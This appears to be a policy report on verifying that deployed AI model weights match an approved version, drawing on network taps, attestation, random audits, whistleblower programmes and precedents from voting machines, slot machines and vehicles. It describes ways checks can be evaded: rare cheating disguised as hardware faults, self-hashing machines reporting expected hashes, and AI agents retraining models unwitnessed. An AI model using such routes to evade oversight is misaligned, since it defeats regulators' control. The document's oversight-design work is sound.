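Rerunning every answer would require a second data centre. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips handles about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of the answers came from a forbidden model, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers, and the number of checks needed does not grow with the fleet.

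However, 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million answers a day. If a more careful operator used a retrained model for only one answer in a million, or 17,000 a day, the same 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of catching it on any one day. Over a year of daily checks, the chance would rise to about two in three.

Whether that is enough depends on what the operator stands to lose. Cankaya and Shavit both assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will break the rule only if it can go on looking compliant. It should be deterred when

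chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the penalty for getting caught is ten times the gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should be enough to deter an operator. A covert adversary can't keep retrying as an open attacker can, because a single failure exposes it. It also risks being caught later, since the verifier can recheck old records with better tests. This reasoning fails if the penalty is small or the operator no longer cares who finds out.

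### When a check fails

The operator fails the check if it cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, or produces traffic that does not match it. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The operator may have used other weights or recorded the wrong batch size, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip, or the checking software may have a bug.

Genuine faults are common in large data centres. Extrapolating from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 chips. The agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but if it accepts faults as an excuse too readily, cheats will use that excuse and the checks will stop deterring anyone.

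Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system beforehand, learn what its usual false alarms look like, and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft leaves those steps open. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then perhaps a temporary halt to the cluster or a partial penalty.

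Under a freezing rule, the verifier could also rerun more records from the same servers. A stray bit flip would spoil one answer, while a retrained model in regular use should fail repeatedly. If the operator used a modified model only very rarely, it would still look much like a fault.

### What existing hardware allows

According to the summary of a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, which would include a freezing rule, but could after five years of serious effort. The report can sound more optimistic than the others because it also finds that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, some of them with existing hardware. Those are mostly agreements to pool resources or share knowledge.

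Harack and colleagues see two ways to do this. One uses the confidential computing features that leading AI chips already have, so it could start soon. The other adds new recording devices to the network, much as Cankaya proposes. They think these devices might take as little as several months of focused work to develop, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to design and bring into wide use.

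The reports differ most over how far to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips, or of the next generation, will withstand a determined state. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Harack and colleagues are more willing to use existing chips, but only if both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They accept that unrestricted physical access would defeat any control built into a chip. All three would therefore put guards or cameras around the machines.

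They also disagree about where the checking should happen. Harack and colleagues want the parties to build and guard a neutral data centre together, to which operators would send encrypted data. Cankaya keeps everything on the operator's site, which avoids moving the weights but means guarding a separate checking room in every data centre. A domestic regulator with a handful of operators could probably manage this, but guarding dozens of such rooms in a rival's territory would be a much bigger commitment.

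### Cost and readiness

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 200,000 chips at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, these limits would be $600 million and $60 million. Nobody has built enough of the system to know whether it would meet these targets. Cankaya also wants it to use parts that manufacturers already sell, so that installation takes weeks or months.

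Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. So far they have only simulated it, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They attribute the low speed to the slow programming language they used, and point out that other groups have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at full speed. Ordinary network taps are well established. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic.

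Nobody has shown the whole system working against people trying to beat it. Cankaya calls the draft's account of possible attacks underdeveloped and asks readers with security experience to point out what is wrong with it. The draft's open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that guards and sensors will stop the operator from communicating with its servers by radio or through the power lines, which is a large job in itself.

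### Secrecy and abuse

The isolated machines pose the greatest risk to the operator because they include computers that the verifier chose and programmed, and these computers handle the weights. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from these machines could matter, while the operator's own servers can tolerate a small leak. A machine programmed to leak could reveal one bit by giving a different result from the others, so the operator and verifier need to agree on how many such faults to allow.

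The tests can also be used to spy. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier that checks whether a rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns something about the rival's military. A rule against changing the weights leaves less room for this, because the verifier only has to check whether the hash matches and whether the rerun succeeds. The operator could insist that the isolated machines run no other tests.

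It would have good reason to insist, because the same machines could do much more than check weights. Cankaya's system can run any agreed program over old records, including AI inspectors that search users' requests for forbidden uses. A regulator that began by checking weights would have most of what it needed to search users' conversations. Baker and colleagues worry more generally that verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They propose limiting verification to very large clusters, vetting every monitoring device and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

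### Hidden computers and the people who know about them

These devices can only monitor data centres that the verifier knows about. To find others, Shavit would track AI chips from the factory onwards and inspect a random sample to confirm that each is where its owner says, as would Baker and colleagues. Satellite images and financial records can help, although a state could put a data centre underground or underwater. Cankaya leaves undeclared data centres out of scope.

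Tracking works best against large operations. Shavit observes that people can run a finished model on consumer hardware, so tracking could easily miss a modified copy run for a few favoured customers. No proposal offers a technical way to find an operation that small, so a regulator would have to hear about it from someone who knew.

Baker and colleagues describe how a whistleblower programme could make this more likely. Employees would be allowed to see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told the verifier. They would also meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for a company or government to silence them. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage them to speak. Under a freezing rule, an operator might have to show its deployment engineers a dated statement that the weights had not changed since approval, so that anyone who had helped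 to replace the weights would know the statement was false.

Interviews can catch people who are trying to hide something, because a group that has agreed on a false story may tell it inconsistently. The two sides would agree in advance on what the questions could cover, to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues considered better lie detectors but chose not to recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

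Both methods also protect the technical checks, because tampering with a tap or a chip usually takes several people. Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on these methods alone, but value them as a parallel check that states could set up quickly.

They are probably better at exposing a secret training project than a change to an existing model. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential witnesses. Retraining a finished model and loading it onto the servers might take only a few engineers. If an AI agent did the work, as in the maintenance test that Irregular ran, there might be no human witness. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but the operator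 would do that training.

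## How do regulators check that approved software in other industries is unchanged?

Regulators of voting machines, slot machines and vehicles already have to check that machines in use still run the software that somebody approved. They divide the work differently:

| | US voting machines | Slot machines | Vehicles under UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the code | An accredited laboratory | A test laboratory or the regulator | The manufacturer, which must show the authority enough for its checks |
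| Who makes the reference hash | The laboratory | The laboratory or the regulator | The manufacturer |
| Who runs the check | County staff, often with the vendor's help | The regulator's inspectors | The manufacturer, though inspectors can read a software number |
| What can follow a mismatch | In Texas in 2020, laboratories examined the file that differed and cleared it | Inspectors can remove the storage and read it separately | The authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate |

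### Voting machines

A manufacturer that wants federal certification for a voting system must give an accredited laboratory its source code, the program as its engineers wrote it. The laboratory then makes the approved version itself, in a procedure described in the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?*:

1. The laboratory reviews the source code against the federal guidelines.
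2. It gets any ready-made software the system needs, such as an operating system, from trusted outside suppliers and checks the hashes.
3. It completely erases a computer, copies the source code onto it and confirms that the files are the ones it reviewed. It then compiles them into a program that the voting machine can run. The manufacturer may watch.
4. It installs the program on the voting hardware, hashes every file and tests the result.

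Because the laboratory compiles the program, the manufacturer cannot submit one version for review and supply another for testing. The hashes come from the same files that the laboratory tests. Counties later check their machines against these hashes without needing to see the source code.

In 2026 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that runs the programme, published the results of two field reviews from the previous year. It needs permission from state or local officials to carry out such reviews. The summary in *Benton County, Washington Hash Verification Project* (2026) reports hashes for two servers, one that prepares ballots and one that counts votes. Both matched. Staff also confirmed that the scanning laptop and the accessible ballot-marking station belonged to the certified configuration, but the summary includes no hashes for them.

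The other review, in Arizona, covered more machines. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026), county staff checked the workstation that manages elections, all four central scanners, all 23 polling-place scanners and seven randomly chosen ballot-marking devices. For the scanners and ballot-marking devices, they copied the software onto USB drives and hashed it on a separate laptop. All 35 machines matched. The Commission recommended that the county check a sample regularly, including before and after elections and whenever it upgrades the system.

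Cochise County's equipment comes from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US maker of voting machines. ES&S wrote the checking procedure, trained the county's staff and sent an employee to help, but the employee did not touch the machines. Officials in Texas had found five years earlier that this separation between the vendor and the machines matters.

### What went wrong in Texas

In 2020 Brian Mechler, an engineer testing ES&S software for the Texas secretary of state, forgot to load the reference hash before running a check. The program that compares the hashes returned an error because it had nothing to compare, but a second program, which ES&S had written to report the result, displayed a match. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* reports that the same thing happened with every ES&S model Mechler tested. A county that made the same mistake could have recorded a pass without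 comparing any hashes.

Mechler's report also described where the reference hashes came from. Appel and Greenhalgh explain in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* that ES&S told its technicians to make "golden" hashes from the first installation and compare later hashes against them. If the first installation contained the wrong software, that same software would pass every later check.

Some checks reported a mismatch, which ES&S told counties to ignore. The mismatch came from a small image file containing a copyright date, which some ballot-marking machines kept when the rest of their software was updated. ES&S expected this mismatch and counted it as a match. Texas officials objected that counties had only the company's word for this, since the check shows that a file differs but not why. Mechler added that a dishonest insider would know which file to tamper with.

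The laboratories examined the image and agreed with ES&S that it was harmless. With the presidential election weeks away, the laboratories, the Commission and the Texas officials let counties use the software. That was probably reasonable for this image. A better long-term solution would have been to approve the older image as well and publish its hash, so that counties could tell it apart from a file that nobody had examined.

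Texas officials complained that ES&S technicians sometimes checked software they had just installed, which defeats the check's purpose of keeping the vendor honest. ES&S denied this, saying its technicians only confirm by some method other than hashing that they have installed the certified version, and then encourage the county to check the hashes. However, under its contract with Collin County, Texas, the warranty would lapse unless ES&S staff carried out acceptance testing, which in Texas includes a hash check.

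Vendors may have ended up in this role partly because the work is hard. Jacob Stauffer, who spent a decade assessing voting machines for California, told Zero Day that the ES&S procedure was too difficult for some election officials and not at all intuitive. After the Texas findings, ES&S said it was simplifying the procedure.

Federal certification had not caught the faulty program. Zero Day found no sign that the laboratories tested whether vendors' checking tools worked, rather than just confirming that a vendor had supplied one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended a standard test for these tools in 2008 and found in 2012 that the Commission still had none. The Cochise County review again used the vendor's certified procedure, and the Commission's report on the review does not mention trying the procedure with a missing or altered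 file.

Even a well-written checker can be fooled if it runs on the machine it is checking. Appel and Greenhalgh point out that a hacker who can replace the vote-counting program can also make the machine report the expected hash. They say this is why election security experts never relied much on hashes and instead want officials to hand-count a random sample of paper ballots and compare the totals.

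### Slot machines

After slot machines became computerized, criminals altered their software to steal from casinos. Today a test laboratory examines each game and hashes the approved version. The gambling industry calls these hashes "signatures", although they are not digital signatures.

Inspectors traditionally check a machine on the casino floor by switching it off, opening it, taking out the storage and reading it on separate equipment. This is slow, and handling the storage can damage it. *GAT*, a 2023 paper by Toms from the test laboratory GLI, describes a quicker method that uses an industry standard called Game Authentication Terminal (GAT). The inspector connects a laptop to the machine by cable and instructs the machine to hash its own software. The inspector can start the hash on one machine, move on to the next and come back for the results.

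This raises the same worry as a voting machine that hashes itself. Toms replies that somebody checked the hashing software externally before it went into the machine. But that check can't show whether somebody has replaced the software since, which is one of the things the inspector wants to find out. Toms accepts that GAT is not a third-party check and recommends using it alongside the traditional method.

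Queensland, in Australia, has a neat way of combining the two. The Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Program Storage Device Verification* (2023) divides a machine's storage into "parent" and "child" devices. The parents hold the code that runs from the moment the machine is switched on until it can calculate a hash. The check works as follows:

1. The inspector removes the parent devices and reads them on separate equipment.
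2. If they match the approved version, the inspector puts them back and restarts the machine.
3. The inspector enters a number called a seed.
4. The parent code combines the seed with the data on the storage devices, and displays the resulting hash for comparison.

The hash in step 4 can be trusted because the inspector has already checked the code that calculates it, and that code has not run anything from the child devices. Regulators or their evaluators can test the second condition beforehand by filling the child devices with garbage data and seeing whether the parent code still works.

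Queensland adopted this method to save time and equipment. Machines increasingly mix several kinds of storage, many of which need custom-made readers, and inspectors would otherwise have to carry all the readers. Manufacturers must therefore put as much as possible on child devices. All storage must still normally be removable, so that inspectors can read it separately when they investigate an incident.

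Like the nonce in hardware attestation, the seed prevents a machine from storing the right answer and displaying it on request. A machine could still pass the check by hashing a complete copy of the approved program stored elsewhere. Queensland makes this harder by requiring a list of every storage device and empty socket in the machine.

Different rules apply to machines that receive software remotely. Inspectors check the machine's seals and confirm that it is running the latest approved version, since an older version might have a fault that the regulator wants removed. The machine can sign the hash of its software so that the regulator can check it remotely.

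Older hash functions are still common. The Washington State Gambling Commission records approved software with SHA-1 and MD5, according to its *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*. Researchers have constructed collisions for both, so a dishonest manufacturer might be able to prepare two programs with the same hash. In Queensland, machines that use an older communications protocol must use a seeded version of SHA-1, while newer ones must support SHA-256. A fresh seed helps because two files built to share an ordinary SHA-1 hash would almost certainly produce different hashes once the seed is included.

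### Vehicles

Many vehicles now receive software updates after they are sold, some over the air. UN Regulation 156 has governed these updates since January 2021 in the countries that apply it. The regulation leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer (*Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021, in Spanish).

Several systems in a car need approval, each under its own UN regulation. The manufacturer can give the approved software for each system an identification number called an RXSWIN, where X is the regulation's number. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives the example of RX79SWIN, for the software covered by Regulation 79 on steering.

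An RXSWIN is a label that the manufacturer chooses, not a hash. The manufacturer must keep a register of all the software covered by each RXSWIN, recording its version and "integrity validation data" before and after every update. This data can be a hash, but the regulation also accepts a checksum, a simpler value designed to detect errors. Queensland's gambling regulator rejects weak checksums because somebody can alter a file and make its checksum still match.

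An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's standard diagnostic port and look it up in the register. The inspector learns which version the car reports but does not hash the software. The manufacturer must therefore protect the number against unauthorised changes, explain to the authority in confidence how it does so, and have its own way of checking that the software matches it.

The approval authority mainly checks that the manufacturer manages updates properly. It examines the manufacturer's procedures, tests a vehicle and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

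Suppose a manufacturer wants to change the steering software in cars that are already on the road:

1. It assesses whether the update affects an approved system, adds or disables functions, or makes earlier test results out of date. It records its conclusions and whether it sought approval.
2. If the update affects the approval, it applies for an extension or a new approval.
3. Once it has one, it changes the RXSWIN and adds the new versions and their integrity data to the register.
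4. It confirms that the update is compatible with the cars that will receive it, and tells their users what will change.

When a change affects the requirements of Regulation 156, the authority can either accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for another test report, according to the English copy in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*. An update that does not change the approved systems needs no new RXSWIN. But the manufacturer first decides which kind of update it has, so a mistake or a lie at that stage could keep the authority from reviewing it at all.

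Countries are still working out how to approve software updates for cars they have already registered. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed harmonising national laws on such updates as an open problem. In May 2026 negotiators were considering whether manufacturers could seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. Germany also reported problems with enforcement after one authority certified a manufacturer's update procedures and another approved its vehicle. It proposed having the same authority do both, but the UK warned that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities.

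### What an AI regulator could copy

The voting-machine programme shows that a regulator can keep a company's secrets within a laboratory and still let many other people check the product. A laboratory that tests AI could examine a closed model, calculate the reference hash from the same files, and give inspectors only the hash. It could not fully copy the trusted build, because rebuilding a large model would mean repeating its training. This hardly matters for a freezing rule, which does not cover how the company made the weights. The laboratory could still quantize the weights itself, which takes much less computation than training, so that it knew where the deployed version came from.

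The tool that compares the hashes should come from someone other than the operator. Laboratory engineers at Washington's gambling regulator wrote their own, EagleCheck, which anyone can download. David Jefferson, commenting on Appel and Greenhalgh's article, argued that the whole checking process should be open source even if the voting software stays secret. An open-source process would also work for AI, because publishing a program that hashes files reveals nothing about the weights.

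Before relying on such a tool, a regulator should check that it can report a failure. Inspectors could run it with no reference hash, on the wrong model, and on a copy with a single weight changed, and it should report a failure each time. The first test would have exposed the ES&S fault in minutes.

Queensland's method also resembles Tinfoil's, in which measured software checks each block of the model's weights as it loads. In both cases, a small, trusted program is used to check a much larger amount of data. But Queensland's inspector takes the first part out of the machine and reads it, while a customer of an AI service has to trust a report from the chip. A regulator with access to the building could read some of the data directly, at least the firmware and startup disks.

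### Where the comparison breaks down

A large AI service runs on far more machines than a county election. The review in Cochise County took two days for 35 machines, though the team did other work as well. The 200,000 AI chips in Cankaya's example would fill 25,000 eight-chip servers, and checking them all at the same pace would take nearly four years. Checking a random sample of 300 servers would take about 17 days and would probably catch a change that affected at least 1% of them all.

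AI servers would be harder than voting machines to keep unchanged after an inspection. A county can seal its voting machines, lock them away and keep them off the internet, but an AI server has to be connected to its users. Its operator can replace the model in minutes, possibly while the inspectors are still in another part of the building. Inspections would therefore have to be combined with attestation or network taps that work continuously.

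AI models also change more often. The voting system in Cochise County received its certificate in November 2022 and was still in use almost three years later. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The vehicle rules accommodate frequent updates by separating software that affects an approval from software that does not. An AI company could separate its website or billing system from the model in this way, but it could not easily divide the model itself, because retraining it on one subject can change its answers on others.

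Elections have another safeguard, because officials can still count the paper ballots if a scanner's software is wrong. AI services have no similar record of what the approved model would have answered, so someone with the weights would have to run it again to find out.

The largest difference may be what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model straight away, whereas someone with a voting machine's code might use it to look for weaknesses but would still need access to the machines to change any votes. A laboratory that kept weights from several AI companies would be an attractive target, so it would make more sense for its staff to test and hash each model on the company's premises, or inside a jointly guarded environment, and take away only the results.

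## Does any law require such checks of AI, and who would hold the reference hash?

AI law in Europe and the United States covers models that change after approval or release, but none of the rules described here requires anyone to record a hash of the weights or check the weights in use against it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

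Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system do not count as substantial if the company described them in the documents for its first assessment. A recruitment system could therefore change its weights every day and keep its approval, provided the changes stay within what the company described.

For most high-risk systems, the company carries out the assessment itself. When an outside body does it, that body can request the trained model and its parameters if other reasonable means of checking have failed. It could then compute a hash, but the Act does not require this.

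Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A GPU performing 10^15 operations a second would need about a century to reach it, whereas the self-editing model that Fan and colleagues tested needed only a few hours on one GPU. If the original developer trains its own model further, the result still counts as the same model under the guidelines, so two versions with different hashes can legally be the same model.

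Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the developer decides what counts as significant.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could presumably demand a hash during an investigation, but it would have nothing to compare that hash with unless somebody had recorded a reference hash when the model was tested.

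### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device seek approval for future changes together with the device itself. The document that describes them is called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, issued in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. A description of each planned modification.
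2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The company could then release that version without another application. The plan would not cover adding tumour detection.

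The guidance does not call for a hash of the weights. The FDA's separate cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices check signatures on their software, but this mainly defends against intruders. A manufacturer that holds the signing key can sign any software.

Under a change control plan, a regulator approves a method of changing the model instead of the one exact version that a freezing rule allows. The regulator could combine the two approaches by registering the hash of every new version along with the test results that the plan requires. An inspector could then check whether the version in a hospital had passed those tests.

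### American rules for the largest models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. According to Kwon and Casper, both laws rely on quarterly summaries of internal use and a yearly review of the company's own safety framework. Neither law defines which changes require an updated disclosure in between, and neither provides for independent verification.

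Kwon and Casper focus mainly on models that companies use only internally, some of which are "helpful-only" versions built to comply with any request. A company can keep retraining an internal model without ever releasing a numbered version, so there is no obvious moment to record a hash. The EU Act exempts research before a system enters service, but it also counts a company's "own use" as putting the system into service, and the boundary between the two is unclear. A freezing rule would have to define that boundary, or an operator could claim that any unapproved weights inspectors found on its servers were for research.

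The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights, and they could then compute the hash themselves. The bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, which Kwon and Casper think would leave internal systems without enforcement. Under the text on congress.wiki, the responsible secretary would have 360 days after enactment to send Congress a detailed recommendation for a permanent framework, which could include a registry of hashes.

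The federal government already sees some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers record a hash or whether anyone checks that the released model is the one they tested.

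### The proposed superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor the most advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include the period after deployment.

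The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and one is enough to make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the capacity of a system to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). (Stan describes the same ability as a warning sign in the sponsors' longer summary, which sounds milder.)

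The model that rewrote some of its own weights in Fan and colleagues' experiment would probably have this trait. Continual learning is a harder case because, if a separate training program updates CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, from its users' corrections, the operator could argue that CodeBot is not modifying itself.

The bill would ban any system able to modify itself, even if its weights had not changed since it was tested. A matching hash would therefore be no defence, and the bill would not work as a rule that freezes weights. The sponsors' definition of superintelligence also covers systems that people could easily modify to become superintelligent. An inspector would have to test what a model could do or become, which is much harder than comparing two hashes.

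Reason argues that today's leading models already have the first trait on the list, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' own press release supports that reading, since it describes current models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. If that reading is right, those models could never have an approved version to freeze.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need to distinguish a model that helps engineers write its successor from one that changes its own weights while deployed, because a hash check can detect only the second.

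### Why product rules fit continual learning badly

Wilf-Townsend argues that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product with fixed abilities. The EU AI Act and SB 53 use training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability. If a model keeps learning after release, that figure becomes less informative over time, and an audit done before release becomes outdated. A model that could not help anyone build a biological weapon when auditors tested it might gain that ability from months of work in a university laboratory, without anyone intending it.

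Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and the model gradually starts to discriminate because of what it learns from an insurance agent's everyday use. The agent may not know how to notice or prevent the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model. The same problem would arise under rules that supervise companies instead of models, because they mostly concern what a developer does before release.

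He suggests that regulators may turn to continuous monitoring, checks on each user's copy, or limits on how developers let their models change. A rule that freezes the model is the extreme form of such limits, and the plans that the EU and the FDA accept are milder forms.

A registry could store the hashes of a model that keeps changing. If a million users each had a copy that changed once a day, a year's hashes would take about 12 GB, which fits on a phone. But nobody would have tested those 365 million versions, so the record would show only that they differed. A company could hash each copy it hosts, but a regulator could hardly require the same of everyone who runs a copy on a personal computer.

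Wilf-Townsend accepts that continual learning may never arrive or may prove harmless. His objection is also weaker against a freezing rule than against the laws he discusses, because a freezing rule requires models to stay the same rather than assuming they will, even though this means losing useful updates.

### Recording the first hash

A registry of approved versions would need hashes of the files that evaluators tested, preferably made without creating another copy of the weights. The evaluators could bring their own hashing program to an isolated machine on the operator's premises, load the weights once, then hash and test that copy in one session. The operator can inspect the program beforehand and check that the evaluators take away only the hash and the test results.

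Each entry should also record the hashing procedure, any adapters, and every quantized copy that the operator plans to run. Five major updates a year, each with four deployed copies, would produce 20 entries, so the registry would be small.

The public part of each entry could contain the product's name, approval date and current status, along with a salted commitment to the hash. Inspectors would receive the hash and the salt in confidence. The attested software on the server could also hold the salt, recompute the commitment and include it in its report, so that customers could compare it with the public entry without learning the hash. The regulator could wait until release day to publish an entry, to avoid revealing a company's plans to its competitors.

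### Urgent fixes

Most security fixes change the serving software but not the weights. The registry should therefore list approved software separately from approved weights, so that an operator can fix a flaw in the operating system without anyone retesting the model. The operator could install such a fix immediately if it registered the new software first and gave the regulator the code to review afterwards.

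When the weights have a dangerous fault, the quickest safe response is usually to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. The rule could allow this without a new application if the earlier version had been approved. The registry would have to mark versions whose approval the regulator had since withdrawn, or an operator might restore one with a known flaw.

If no earlier version is safe, the regulator could grant a temporary approval after a short set of tests. The operator would register the hash before loading the new weights, and the approval would lapse unless the full tests followed within a set time. Without that limit, an operator could avoid the full tests by calling every update urgent.

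### How often to check, and what follows a mismatch

Marino and Lane argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) that AI systems change too quickly for people to check them by hand, and that information even a fraction of a second old can give the wrong result. They want software to assess compliance continuously, using evidence that a verifier can confirm even when its source is untrustworthy. They describe confirming such evidence remotely as an open problem. That is fair for AI law as a whole, which covers matters such as the quality of training data, but checking a hash of the weights is a much narrower task, and Tinfoil's customers can already do it if they trust the hardware.

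A regulator can choose how often to check by deciding how short a breach it wants to catch. If checks come at random moments, on average once every *d* days, the chance of missing a change that lasts *t* days is

P = e^(−t/d)

Suppose an operator loads different weights onto a server for 16 hours, as long as the July 2025 Grok incident lasted. Monthly checks would miss this about 98% of the time, daily checks about half the time, and hourly checks almost never. Only automated checks, such as attestation, can run every hour, so inspectors should visit mainly to confirm that the automated checks work.

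A mismatch should lead first to finding out what the file is:

| What inspectors find | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The approved weights, arranged differently | Wrong hashing procedure | Hash them again in the recorded order |
| An older approved version | A missed update or an unreported return to it | Check that its approval still stands |
| An unregistered quantized copy | An engineering shortcut | Withdraw the copy until evaluators have tested it |
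| Weights that match no entry | Retraining, an edit or another model | Preserve the file, take the server out of service and investigate |

Marino and Lane want a compliance check to give enough detail for someone to repair the fault, which a hash mismatch alone does not. Under a freezing rule the repair is easy, because the operator can reload the approved version. But reloading it immediately would destroy the best evidence of what the server had been running, so the operator should have to save a copy of the running version first. A lesson from the Texas voting machines is that the regulator, not the operator, should decide whether a difference is harmless.

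### Who should hold the registry?

A government agency has the strongest claim to hold the reference hash, because it can require companies to register, and it can withdraw approvals and impose penalties. It would also outlast any single contract or company. But it may lack people who can examine a large model, and political pressure could influence what it approves or publishes. The secrecy around the US framework shows that a government body will not necessarily give the public evidence that people can check.

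A test laboratory would have the technical staff and would already have handled the files while evaluating them. But if the companies it tests also pay it, it has a reason to be lenient, since they could switch to another laboratory. With several competing laboratories, an inspector might also have to search several registries to learn whether a version was approved.

Evaluators who work inside the company are the most likely to notice a change between formal tests. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreed to similar arrangements with four organisations, and can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements depend on the company's agreement, which is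 a weak basis for enforcing a rule against it. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power plants, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. Embedded AI evaluators would need similar legal backing before a regulator could rely on them.

The laboratory would compute the reference hash when it tests the model, the agency would hold the registry and decide what to approve, and the embedded evaluators would run surprise checks. Each would keep a copy of the registry that allows new entries but no deletions, so that none could quietly replace a reference hash. The agency should pay the laboratory from fees it collects from every operator, so that a company cannot reward a lenient tester with more work.
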